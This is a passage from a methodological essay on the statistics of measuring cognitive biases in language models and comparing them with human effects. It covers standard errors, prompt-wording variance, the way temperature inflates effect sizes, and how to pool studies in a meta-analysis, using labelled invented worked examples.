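Here n is the total number of scores, s̄ is their average, and the sum includes each pair in both orders. If scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as one observation.

Miller applied this to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. On MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

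A simpler method for repeated calls, which Miller also recommends, is to average the results for each item and calculate the standard error from those averages. An experiment with five items then has five observations, regardless of the number of calls. Kraishan tested each bias this way.

Suppose the average score in the worked example is 0.15. The five item averages would typically give a standard error of about 0.070, slightly below 0.073 because this method ignores the variance between models. The average is then 2.14 standard errors from zero. With five observations, the threshold for significance at the 5% level is 2.78 standard errors, so the result is not significant (p = 0.10). In a test on the 350 separate scores, the same average would be more than ten standard errors from zero.

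A mixed model is a regression that uses all the scores at once to estimate how much of the variance comes from language models, items, their combinations and calls. Averaging over language models and calls loses this information. A mixed model can also handle missing answers and unequal numbers of calls. Researchers can put its estimates into the variance formula to plan the next experiment.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, recommends a version suited to right-or-wrong answers. The AI Security Institute offers a Bayesian version called HiBayES.

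Mixed models can still overstate significance when there are few items. Many programs report a Wald test, which divides the estimate by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. For a score 2.14 standard errors from zero, this gives p = 0.03, whereas the item-level test on the same data gave p = 0.10.

The normal distribution would be right if the standard error were known exactly. With five items, the standard error is a rough guess, because the program estimates the spread of all possible items from only those five. About one time in eleven, the estimated spread will be less than half the true one. If there is no bias and the item effects are normally distributed, the usual threshold of 1.96 produces false positives in about 12% of experiments with five items, 8% with ten and 6% with thirty, instead of the intended 5%.

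Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters. It puts the false-positive rate at 8% to 12% for studies that rank 11 to 20 models and treat each model as a cluster.

Small-sample corrections exist for both methods, and the simplest is to take the threshold from a t distribution based on the number of items. None of these corrections makes up for having too few items. For example, a sign test, which uses only the direction in which each item moved, cannot reach p = 0.05 with five items. Even if all five move the same way, p is 0.0625, because five coin tosses all land on the same side one time in sixteen.

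Comparisons between two models on the same items are more precise than these figures suggest. If an item produces a large shift in both models, subtracting one model's score from the other's, item by item, removes the shift they share. With five items, ten repeats and the standard deviations from the worked example, the standard error of the difference is about 0.075, compared with 0.121 if the two sets of scores are treated as unrelated. A study can therefore show that one model is more prone to anchoring than another even if it is too small to establish how strong anchoring is.

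### Why more data can make an interval worse

A confidence interval that leaves out a source of variation becomes more misleading as the sample grows. Messing demonstrated this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The target was the average rating across three model judges and five wordings. With samples of 100 comparisons, intervals calculated from one judge and one wording contained the target at a reasonable rate. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals contained it only 78% of the time, because the larger sample had narrowed them around the average for that one judge and wording instead of the target.

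In Messing's applications to safety ratings and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for variation across wordings and judges. The gap is larger in the worked example, about 80%, because it has only five items.

Some published intervals are narrower still because they reflect only variation between reruns of the same tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models as agents on command-line tasks, such intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Messing advises readers to treat an interval based only on reruns as a lower bound on the uncertainty. Error bars that come from repeated calls in a bias study are also a lower bound.

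### Which items and models the claim covers

The right standard error depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Statisticians call a factor random if the items or models in the study represent a larger population, and fixed if they are the whole population of interest. Treating a factor as fixed removes its own term from the variance formula. In the worked example, this choice changes the standard error almost sevenfold.

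| What the claim covers | Standard error |
|---|---|
| These seven models on these five items | 0.011 |
| Models like these on these five items | 0.028 |
| These seven models on items like these | 0.070 |
| Models like these on items like these | 0.073 |

The smallest standard error supports only a narrow claim, that these seven models would give much the same average if somebody ran the same five items again. That is useful for checking whether an experiment is repeatable. But a manager who asks a model about a failing project is in effect writing a sixth item, and an analysis that treats the first five as the whole population does not apply to it. According to Messing's summary of their report, Keller and colleagues draw the same distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the wider range of questions it represents.

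Treating models as fixed is easier to defend. A company choosing between two named products, for example, only needs to know about those two. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' replies, recommends treating models as fixed in such cases and as random when drawing conclusions about competent language models in general. Messing treats models as fixed by default because researchers usually choose them deliberately. By the tutorial's standard, a paper that concludes that "language models show anchoring" needs to treat models as random, even if they were picked for convenience.

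However, researchers don't draw models at random from a list of all models, and related models provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Kraishan's seven models include two from each of three developers and one from a fourth. If models from the same developer were always equally biased, the seven would be equivalent to 49/13, or about 3.8, independent models. The true figure is probably between 3.8 and seven if developers are independent of one another, and lower if they are not. The formula also assumes that the next model will resemble those in the study, but a new training method could make that false within months.

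### When the effect depends on the wording

The worked example leaves out wording, which can matter as much as the choice of items. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* warns that any result from a single prompt may be a product of that prompt's form. If a study uses W wordings and applies each to all its items, the variance formula gains a term σ²(wording)/W. A study with one wording cannot estimate this term from its data. If the true effect varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.10, its standard error would be at least 0.10, however many items and models it used.

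Pagliaro (2026) measured this source of error directly in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*. Pagliaro tested eleven biases in eight models with paired control and treatment prompts, and worded the prompts in more than one way. The uncertainty of each result was split into a statistical part, which comes from the limited number of calls and shrinks with more calls, and a systematic part, which comes from differences between prompt wordings and stays the same however many calls are made.

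For most biases, the systematic part was larger. Many effects of non-trivial size were significant in a mixed model fitted to the individual calls but not in a conservative test across formulations. The sunk cost effect was weak or negligible in all eight models, and anchoring was weak on questions about factual quantities.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose a researcher writes four wordings of a paradigm and collects 100 scores with each, and the average shifts are 0.30, 0.20, 0.00 and −0.10, for an overall average of 0.10. If scores within a wording have a standard deviation of 0.20, a test on all 400 scores puts the overall average about eight standard errors from zero. A test on the four wording averages has a standard error of 0.091, so the same overall average is only 1.1 standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.39. Collecting 1,000 scores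 per wording would strengthen the first result but leave the second almost unchanged.

A mixed model can give the same result as the call-level test if it has the wrong structure. Researchers often let each wording have its own baseline, because some wordings draw higher answers than others, but assume that the treatment moves the answer equally in all of them. The model then cannot represent a bias that appears in two wordings and vanishes or reverses in the others, and its standard error for the treatment effect keeps shrinking as calls accumulate. To avoid this, researchers have to let the treatment effect vary between wordings and use enough wordings to estimate that variation.

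The call-level test can show that these particular prompts shift a model's answers, which may be all a company needs to know about a prompt it sends thousands of times a day. Only the wording-level test supports the claim that the model has the bias. A nonsignificant result on the wording-level test is weak evidence that there is no bias, because a test with a handful of wordings misses many real effects. In the invented example, the interval still includes shifts as large as 0.39.

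By this standard, the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues is smaller than its 200 scenarios suggest. It measures differences between scenarios well, but it has only one pair of templates per bias, so it cannot measure how much a different pair would change the score. Kraishan's items come from the same templates and have the same limitation.

More wordings help only if they all test the same thing. Messing wrote five versions of the MMLU prompt, and one left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many of the model's replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded that version because it changed the answer format as well as the words. Wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance without it, but would have accounted for 70% if it had been included and the cut-off replies marked as wrong. This decision is harder in bias research, because a new wording of an anchoring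 question can also change how relevant the anchor seems. Researchers have to decide which wordings belong to the paradigm before they see the scores, or they could remove the disagreement between wordings by dropping the ones that disagree.

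## Comparing a model's bias with the human one

Researchers often want to know whether a model is more or less biased than people. The answer depends on which scale they use for the two effects and which human result they compare the model with. The most common scale in psychology can make identical shifts look very different.

### Why standardised effects come out too large

Cohen's d, which Klein and colleagues reported for people, is a standardised mean difference:

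d = (mean treatment answer − mean control answer) / standard deviation

An anchor can shift the average estimate by the same amount in people and in a model but produce very different standardized effects, because the shift is divided by the standard deviation of the estimates. Suppose the anchor raises both averages by 10. If the people's estimates have a standard deviation of 40, their effect is 10 / 40, or 0.25, which psychologists would call small. If the estimates from repeated calls to the model have a standard deviation of 5, its effect is 10 / 5, or 2, which they would call enormous.

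In an experiment on people, the standard deviation mostly reflects differences between individuals, who know different things and use rating scales differently. Answers from repeated calls to one model vary instead because tokens are sampled at random. The nearest human equivalent would be asking one person the same question many times and erasing their memory after each answer.

The researcher controls part of this spread through the temperature. Suppose a model answers either 4 or 5 on a rating scale. Setting the temperature to T raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table shows how this changes the effects of two treatments. At a temperature of 1, the first raises the probability of answering 5 from 30% to 70%, and the second raises it from 10% to 30%.

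| Temperature | Shift (30% to 70%) | d | Shift (10% to 30%) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.90 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 69 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

The left-hand treatment changes which answer is more probable, so its d grows without limit as the temperature falls. The right-hand treatment leaves 4 as the more probable answer, so its effect disappears. At a temperature of 0.1, a researcher would probably get only 4s in both groups and could not calculate d.

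If people and models have answered the same items on the same scale, the raw difference is a better measure than the standardized difference. It also suits practical questions. A manager, for example, cares how many percentage points an anchor adds to a budget, not how that compares with the spread of a model's answers. The signed bias score is a raw difference expressed as a share of the scale.

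Raw differences cannot be averaged across items in different units, such as dollars and kilometres. One solution is to divide both shifts by the human standard deviation, which gives 0.25 for both people and the model in the anchoring example. Neither method fully removes the influence of temperature, because the shift itself changes with temperature in the table.

### Fourteen studies at different temperatures

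Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, measured this inflation in real experiments. They took 14 text-based studies from Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that repeated published experiments with new participants. For each set-up they collected 1,000 responses from Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5 (1.0 for GPT-4o).

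At the two lowest temperatures, 0.1 and 0.5, 12 effects were above 4.0, and the largest was 21.6. No effect in Many Labs 2 exceeded 2.0, even among the original studies. Most effects shrank as the temperature rose.

Saynova and colleagues expected temperature to change only the variance of the answers, and their histograms seemed to confirm this. But in three cases, a significant positive effect at one temperature became a significant negative effect at another. A change in variance alone cannot reverse the sign of an effect, so the average answers must have moved too. The sign can reverse when a treatment moves the most probable answer in one direction and the average answer in the other.

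The researchers also tested whether models could predict which findings hold up in people. Nine of the 14 findings had replicated in Many Labs 2. If a model showed a significant effect in the original direction, the researchers counted that as a prediction that the study would replicate. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that were right with the share of replicable studies that the model identified. Excluding two settings with only five usable studies, the best score was 0.77, for Mistral at a temperature of 1.0.

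That is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that called all 14 studies replicable would score 0.78. The models made few wrong positive predictions, whereas that rule would be wrong about all five studies that failed to replicate. But with only five such studies, the models had few chances to make that mistake.

### A replication of 156 experiments

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 published psychology and management experiments with language models. The 2025 version of the paper covers GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, all of which are now old. Each experiment presents a written scenario and asks for a response. The experiments cover a wide range of topics, so the results are more useful for general comparisons between models and people than for comparisons of cognitive bias.

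The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects (the effects of one feature on its own) and 46% to 63% of the interactions (where the effect of one feature depends on another). Replication rates were lower for studies about race, gender and ethics. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, the project included nearly 700 tests of main effects and more than 160 of interactions.

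The effects were also much larger than in people. Cui and colleagues measured them as Fisher Z values, which were about two to three times the human ones. Fisher Z is a transformed correlation. For two groups of equal size,

r = d / √(d² + 4) and Z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Z has the same weakness because it depends on d. In the anchoring example, the same shift of 10 gives a Z of 0.12 for people and 0.88 for the model, about seven times as large. For small effects, Z is roughly half of d, so a model whose answers were a third to a half as spread out as people's would produce the reported ratio even if its answers shifted no further than theirs.

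Li Ning, who led the project, thinks that models show both larger differences between groups and smaller differences within them. That may be right, but a ratio of Z values can't distinguish the two. The result is good evidence that standardised effects from these models are too large to substitute for human ones, but weak evidence that the models were two to three times as easily influenced.

When the original study found no significant effect, the models produced one in 68% to 83% of cases. The narrow spread of the models' answers helps explain this too. Suppose a treatment shifts the average by 2 points, and each group has 100 answers. With a standard deviation of 40, the standard error of the difference is 5.7, so the shift is not significant. Reducing the standard deviation to 5 lowers the standard error to 0.7, which makes the same shift highly significant.

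Some of these extra effects may be real human effects that the original studies were too small to detect, and others may be reactions to prompt details that make no difference to people. Telling them apart would require new experiments on people.

The 2024 version of the paper reports different figures because it covers GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 reproduced 75.4% of the main effects and produced significant results for 71.6% of those that had not been significant in people. The average correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.24 in the original studies. After trimming extreme values, Cui and colleagues found that the model's correlation was on average 1.43 times the human one. The later figure of "two to three times" may be higher partly because it uses Fisher Z, which has no upper limit, while a correlation cannot exceed 1.

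Of 499 effects, 51.5% were larger in GPT-4 than in the original study and 29.1% were smaller, counting only cases where the original effect fell outside GPT-4's 95% confidence interval. Because the inflation was so uneven, dividing GPT-4's results by 1.43 would not recover the human effects.

The models and the human participants did not always see the same materials. The team rewrote some for the models, adding explanations where a model had trouble with a concept. GPT-4 reproduced fewer effects in the studies that needed these changes.

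### Newer models

In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on ten more recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. Several are small, cheap models rather than their developers' strongest. The team rebuilt 12 human studies, among them the framing experiments of Tversky and Kahneman and the anchoring experiments of Jacowitz and Kahneman, and ran them at a temperature of 1.

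Where people had shown an effect in a particular direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect. Of the results that matched the human direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the published size, and overestimates were more common than underestimates. In the framing task, most models chose the sure option whether the wording described gains or losses.

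A success rate of half is well below the 73% to 81% that Cui and colleagues found. The two projects used different experiments and different criteria for success, so the gap does not mean that newer models resemble people less. The newer study does show that distorted effect sizes were not limited to the models of 2023 and 2024.

### One model is not a population

Some experiments fail completely when repeated calls to a model replace a group of people. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, calls this population collapse and demonstrates it with the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their choices. The task is part of PsyAgentBench, a set of classic psychology experiments adapted for language models. On each call, the model states a preference and estimates what percentage of respondents share it. The score is this estimate minus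 the percentage of all calls that actually stated the same preference.

Suppose a model chooses the same option in 95 of 100 calls, and in each of those 95 it estimates that 70% of respondents will agree. The score for those calls is −25 points, which looks like a strong tendency to underestimate agreement, even though 70% might be a sensible guess about a group of people. The guess is wrong here only because the "respondents" are all the same model.

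This happened in PsyAgentBench, where the score was negative in every condition, by 3.8 to 18.5 points, the reverse of the human effect. Bose treats the result as an artefact and recommends scoring the estimates against an outside population. Another common way to measure false consensus is to compare the estimates of people who made different choices. That would also be difficult with a model, because hardly any calls would produce the less popular choice.

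The same problem affects any statistic that depends on the distribution of respondents' answers, such as the standard deviation in Cohen's d. Researchers have tried to restore human variety by assigning each call a persona with characteristics such as age, occupation and personality traits. Wong and Maier, in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, report pilot results from repeating Many Labs 2 studies this way. Personas made the variance of the answers 2.4 times as large on average. The share of studies that gave the same result as the human replication rose from 7.7% to 37.5%.

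That improvement is modest, because multiplying the variance by 2.4 multiplies the standard deviation by only about 1.55. If the shift stayed at 10, the model's d in the anchoring example would fall from 2 to 1.3, which is still five times the human value. Matching the human spread would require 64 times the model's original variance.

Personas can also hide the effect under study. In another PsyAgentBench task, a second participant sometimes did the model a favour before asking for something burdensome. The model always agreed when its persona was described as warm and cooperative, and almost never when it was described as sceptical and independent-minded. The favour made no difference with either persona, so the experiment measured only the persona's effect.

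Mixing models is another way to add variety. Liu and colleagues drew each simulated participant at random from their ten models. The mixture matched human effect sizes better than nine of the ten individual models, but it scored only 0.19 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

### Which human result to use

The human effect is also an estimate, and the choice of estimate can reverse the conclusion. The results of the original disease problem give a d of about 1.2 when converted using the odds of each choice, which is twice the 0.60 that Klein and colleagues found when they repeated the experiment. Liu and colleagues list two meta-analyses of framing, by Kühberger in 1998 and by Steiger and Kühberger in 2018, with average effects of 0.31 and 0.52. A model with a framing effect of 0.60 would therefore show half the human effect, the same effect or nearly twice the effect, depending on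 the source.

Original studies often report effects that are too large, because journals have tended to prefer large and statistically significant results. A meta-analysis draws on more data, but it averages over many tasks and groups of people, so a lower estimate may partly reflect weaker versions of the task. If a model has answered the disease problem, a large replication of that problem is a closer match than an average over all framing experiments.

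A human baseline is harder to set for sunk cost because estimates of the effect vary widely. The airline question produced a difference of 69 percentage points between Arkes and Blumer's first two groups, whereas Klein and colleagues found only a small effect with their football ticket question. PsyAgentBench sets the human baseline at about 35 points, citing Arkes and Blumer together with a meta-analysis of escalation of commitment, a broader phenomenon. Bose acknowledges that such baselines reduce mixed literatures to single numbers. A single number also has no margin of error, so it can't be used to test whether a model differs from humans by more than chance.

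A claim that a model is "human-like" depends heavily on the exact human baseline, while a finding of no effect, as with sunk cost in PsyAgentBench, barely depends on it. Bose planned to score each result by whether its direction and size matched the baseline within a fixed tolerance. Bose later dropped the plan because any tolerance wide enough to be reasonable for five very different effects was too wide to distinguish between them.

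Liu and colleagues handle part of this problem well by scoring only effects that later research on people has supported. But they still compare the size of each effect with the original published estimate. If those estimates are too high, the models overestimate the true human effects even more often than the study reports.

The cleanest comparison gives people and models the same items, as Hagendorff and colleagues did with their reflection puzzles. This takes more work than looking up a published number, but it also provides the raw human answers, so the comparison need not rely on standardised effects.

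### What a matching average can hide

Even if a model's average bias exactly matches the human average, the model may not respond as people do, because many small shifts can have the same average as a few large ones.

Anchoring in PsyAgentBench is an example. The human baseline for the anchoring index is about 0.49. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B had a median index of zero on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, where the anchor was the only information available. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of question would give an average of about 0.48, close to the human value. But the model ignored the anchor on general-knowledge questions and more or less copied it on the others, while people typically move part of the way toward it.

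Averages across experiments can hide differences between a model's biases and people's. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-5 Nano to act as a human participant, its effects had nearly the same average and spread as the human effects. But the correlation between the two sets of effects was only about 0.30, so the model often showed a large effect where people showed a small one, and vice versa.

When a task has a correct answer, researchers can compare a model's mistakes with the ones people make. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested seven models and found that only 80 of 419 wrong answers, or 19%, were the mistake people typically make. Other errors outnumbered the human one in every model, including GPT-4, which made the human mistake 5 times and other mistakes 18 times in 120 answers. Some of the other errors were quite unlike a bias. For example, Google's Bard correctly worked out which two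 cards to turn over in a logic puzzle, but then named only one of them in its final answer.

The models also differed from people in which versions of a task were easier for them. Psychologists have written versions of some of these tasks that explain the problem more fully, and people solve them more often. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tried three of these versions, and only the one about the probability of having AIDS after a positive test was generally easier for the models. They suggest that the models may have done better on the classic versions because those were in the training data.

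The models in this study date from 2023, and some of their mistakes were calculation errors that newer models would probably avoid. The study also took the typical human mistake from the psychological literature instead of testing people alongside the models. People make atypical mistakes too, so the contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, though a gap of four to one is large.

Even when a model makes the same mistake as people, the cause may differ. *Representation Without Control* (2026) discusses this for the realization effect, in which people take more risk after a loss on paper than after one they have cashed in. In the experiment, only the wording distinguishes the two kinds of loss, so a model could reproduce the pattern by reacting to particular phrases without tracking which kind of loss had occurred.

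One way to compare a model's bias with the human one is to change an item so that people's answers should change, and see whether the model's answers change in the same way. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small changes in wording that greatly altered the meaning. The models' answers then diverged noticeably from people's, even those of Centaur, a model trained on human responses from psychology experiments. Schröder and colleagues conclude that researchers need to check a model against human answers for every new application, because agreement on one set of items does not guarantee agreement on the next.

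## Combining several studies into one estimate

A meta-analysis pools the results of separate studies and measures how much they disagree. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter in the handbook of the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, opens with a section headed "Do not start here!" The arithmetic is simple, and most of the judgment comes earlier, when researchers decide which results answer the same question.

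### Choosing the studies

The question "Are language models biased?" is too broad for pooling studies. Several studies could together answer a narrower question, such as whether a number that the prompt describes as irrelevant pulls a model's estimate towards it. Deeks and colleagues discuss the common complaint that meta-analysis mixes apples and oranges, and reply that this is fine if the question is about fruit. An average over anchoring, framing and sunk cost would describe bias in general, so it would be of little use to a manager with a failing project, who is concerned with sunk cost in particular.

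Which studies to include depends on the question the pooled estimate is meant to answer. An estimate of anchoring, for example, might include only studies that use either a control prompt or a pair of low and high anchors, tell the model explicitly that the anchor is irrelevant, report the direction of the effect as well as its size, and give a standard error that reflects differences between items. Researchers should write these rules before they see the results, or they can exclude inconvenient studies for reasons that sound methodological.

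A meta-analysis of persuasion shows how many papers the inclusion rules can exclude. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) tests whether models persuade people better than human writers do. It has nothing to do with cognitive bias, but it includes every step and is small enough to follow easily. A search of five databases returned 199 records, or 112 without duplicates. Screening the titles and abstracts removed 63 of these. Of the remaining 49 papers, 38 had unsuitable designs and four lacked the necessary statistics, which left seven.

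The search covered only titles, using words such as "persuasion". A similar search for "anchoring" would miss the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues because its title doesn't mention a specific bias.

AI agents can now do much of this work. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used them to find, screen and read papers and extract the results for a meta-analysis of how well people perform tasks with help from generative AI. The agents reduced 15,495 records to 420 papers with 1,955 effects. A separate agent, built on another company's model, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the inclusion decisions, and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. As the researchers acknowledge, these samples are small and two models can make the same mistake.

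Vaccaro and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed papers. In research on model bias, that rule would exclude many results that have appeared only as preprints, and the models may be obsolete by the time a journal publishes them. Hölbling and colleagues included preprints and then repeated the analysis without them, which seems the better approach here.

### Putting the effects on one scale

Studies of bias report signed bias scores, Cohen's d, odds ratios, anchoring indices and losses of accuracy, and only some of these convert into one another. When the answer is a choice between two options, a common approximation is

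d = (√3 / π) × ln(odds ratio)

For the original disease problem, the odds ratio is (72/28) / (22/78), or 9.1, which gives the d of about 1.2 mentioned earlier. The formula assumes that the choice reflects an underlying continuous preference that follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve.

Cohen's d is slightly too large on average in small samples. Multiplying it by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of observations, largely corrects this and gives Hedges' g, the measure in both of these meta-analyses.

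Deeks and colleagues warn that dividing by the standard deviation makes sense only if standard deviations differ between studies because the measurement scales differ. Repeated calls to a model don't meet this condition, because the spread of the answers depends on the temperature setting. Where the raw answers are available, recalculating every study's signed bias score with the same formula is safer. Results published only as bias magnitudes or losses of accuracy can't be included in the average.

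The studies also have to use the same sign convention. Vaccaro and colleagues multiplied effects on completion times and error rates by −1 so that a positive number always meant better performance. For bias scores, a positive number has to mean a bias in the same direction as the human one in every study. This can easily go wrong, as the doubt about Kraishan's framing scores shows.

### Weighting six invented studies

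In an invented example, six studies of anchoring produce signed bias scores of 0.30, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05, −0.10 and −0.20, each with a standard error of 0.05. Individually, three scores are significantly positive, two are significantly negative, and one is not significant.

A common-effect model (many authors call it a fixed-effect model) weights each study by its precision:

wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

mean = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

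SE(mean) = √(1 / Σ wᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the effect in study i. A study with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight. In the example, every study has a weight of 400, so the pooled estimate is the plain average, 0.07, with a standard error of 0.020.

The usual justification for this standard error is that all six studies estimate the same true effect and differ only by chance. Cochran's Q tests that assumption by adding up the squared distances from the mean, each multiplied by its study's weight:

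Q = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − mean)²

If only chance were at work, Q would be close to its degrees of freedom, which are the number of studies minus one. With six studies that is 5, and Q is 75.3, so chance is not a credible explanation. I² expresses the excess as a share of the total:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

where k is the number of studies, and negative values count as zero. The result is 93%. About 93% of the variation between the six results comes from real differences between their effects and 7% from sampling error.

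The between-study variance, τ², measures those real differences on the scale of the effects themselves. The simplest estimate is DerSimonian and Laird's:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σ wᵢ − Σ wᵢ² / Σ wᵢ)

This gives a τ² of 70.3 / 2,000, or 0.035. Because the standard errors are all equal, subtracting the sampling variance (0.0025) from the variance of the six results (0.0377) gives the same value. Its square root, τ, is 0.19, which is the estimated standard deviation of the true effects.

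A random-effects model assumes that each study has its own true effect, drawn from a distribution of possible effects. It calculates the mean in the same way but with new weights:

wᵢ* = 1 / (SEᵢ² + τ²)

Adding τ² to every variance makes the weights more equal. In a Cochrane training example with five trials of hospital rehabilitation, the most precise trial has 39% of the weight in the common-effect model and 34% in the random-effects model. In the invented example, the weights were already equal, so the mean stays at 0.07, but its standard error rises from 0.020 to 0.079.

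The last formula is for the prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, comparable study is likely to lie:

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE(mean)²)

where the mean and its standard error come from the random-effects model. The multiplier t comes from a t distribution, here with k − 2 = 4 degrees of freedom, and equals 2.78.

| Interval (95%) | Result | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common-effect confidence interval | 0.03 to 0.11 | How large is the average effect in these six studies? |
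| Random-effects confidence interval | −0.09 to 0.22 | How large is the average effect in all studies of this kind? |
| Prediction interval | −0.50 to 0.63 | How large might the true effect be in the next study of this kind? |

The first interval excludes zero, so an abstract could truthfully report "a small but significant anchoring effect (p = 0.001)". The third interval shows that this finding would be of little use to someone about to test a new model. If the true effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.19, about 36% of them are negative. Deeks and colleagues say that quoting any average may mislead when effects are in opposite directions.

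The random-effects confidence interval reflects uncertainty about the mean effect only, though readers often mistake it for the range of effects. With 600 studies as varied as these six, the confidence interval would shrink to about 0.05 to 0.08, while the prediction interval would still run from about −0.30 to 0.43. *pimeta* (2021), which describes software for calculating prediction intervals, states that researchers often interpret random-effects results as if the true effect were the same everywhere.

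With only six studies, technical choices also matter. The random-effects interval in the table uses the normal multiplier of 1.96, which ignores the uncertainty in τ². With the Hartung-Knapp adjustment, which takes the multiplier from a t distribution, the interval widens to −0.14 to 0.27. Statisticians disagree about the degrees of freedom for the prediction interval. Deeks and colleagues use k − 1, which gives −0.46 to 0.59. Either choice assumes that the true effects are normally distributed, and six studies are too few to test that.

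### What I² leaves out

I² is a proportion, so an I² of 93% reflects how precise the studies are as well as how much their effects vary. If the true effects varied as they do in the example but each standard error were 0.20, I² would be 47%. With standard errors of 0.01, it would be above 99%. Researchers who can make thousands of model calls for a few dollars will therefore report very high values of I² whether the differences between effects are large or trivial. The standard deviation of the true effects, τ, does not depend on the studies' precision in this way.

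I² also doesn't show the direction of the effects. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026), which treated 126 configurations of AI programming agents as 126 studies, notes that an I² of 80% could mean that all the effects are positive but differ in size, or that some are positive and others negative. Both patterns appear in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026), which pooled the effects of adding examples to a prompt, treating each task as a study. In economics, accuracy fell by an average of 12.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval entirely below zero and an I² of 91%. In chemistry, I² was 95%, but the effects went in opposite directions, so the average change of −5.3 points was not significant.

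### Explaining the differences

Meta-regression asks whether a feature of the studies, called a moderator, predicts the size of their effects. The model is

yᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

where xᵢ is the moderator, uᵢ is the real difference that remains after accounting for it, and eᵢ is sampling error. Suppose that the first three invented studies named the experiment in the prompt and the other three did not, so xᵢ is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. The groups average 0.22 and −0.08, and β₁ is the difference, 0.30.

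Adding the moderator reduces the between-study variance by 69%, from 0.035 to 0.011. But the residual Q, which measures variation within the two groups, is 21.3 on 4 degrees of freedom, so results from studies that handled naming in the same way still differ by far more than chance would explain. A regression without the uᵢ term, which accounts for this remaining variation, would give a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.38 for the difference between the groups. Including the term and using a t distribution widens the interval to 0.04 to 0.56.

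Even this interval overstates the evidence if the researcher found the moderator by testing several features of the studies. Six studies can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways, and only the split in the example, with the three highest results in one group, reaches significance. An irrelevant feature shared by three of the studies therefore has a one-in-ten chance of producing that split. A researcher who checks seven such features has about an even chance of finding at least one "significant" moderator.

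A planned comparison would still not show that naming caused the difference. The three studies that named the experiment might also have used older models, famous items or a lower temperature, and six studies cannot separate the effect of naming from the effects of whatever varies with it. Deeks and colleagues give the example of bone marrow transplants between siblings. Across studies, success may appear to depend on the donor's age when it probably depends on the patient's, because siblings tend to be close in age.

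Meta-regression is not advised with fewer than ten studies, and at least ten studies are recommended for each moderator. A single experiment that gives the same models the same items with and without the name would be better still.

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* uses meta-regression under more favourable conditions. In that experiment, 25,982 American adults gave their opinions on policy issues, some of them after reading a message by one of 24 language models. The moderator was the logarithm of each model's number of parameters, the adjustable values set in training. The models' messages all went through the same procedure with the same kind of respondents, so the effect of size could not be confused with the effects of differences between research teams. It could still be confused with the effects of other differences between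 large and small models, such as their training.

### How cheap calls distort the weights

In medicine, a small standard error usually means that researchers recruited many patients, but in research on language models it may only mean that they ran the same items many times. Suppose the sixth invented study, with the score of −0.20, made 100 times as many calls on the same items and calculated its standard error from the calls. The standard error would fall from 0.05 to 0.005, and the study's weight would rise from 400 to 40,000. It would then hold 95% of the total weight in a common-effect model and move the pooled estimate from 0.07 to −0.18, even though the extra calls would provide no information about how the model responds to other items.

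A random-effects model would give the sixth study only about 17% of the weight, and the mean would stay at 0.06. But this depends on a large τ². When studies mostly agree, τ² is small and the random-effects weights are close to the common-effect ones, so the study with the most calls again gets most of the weight.

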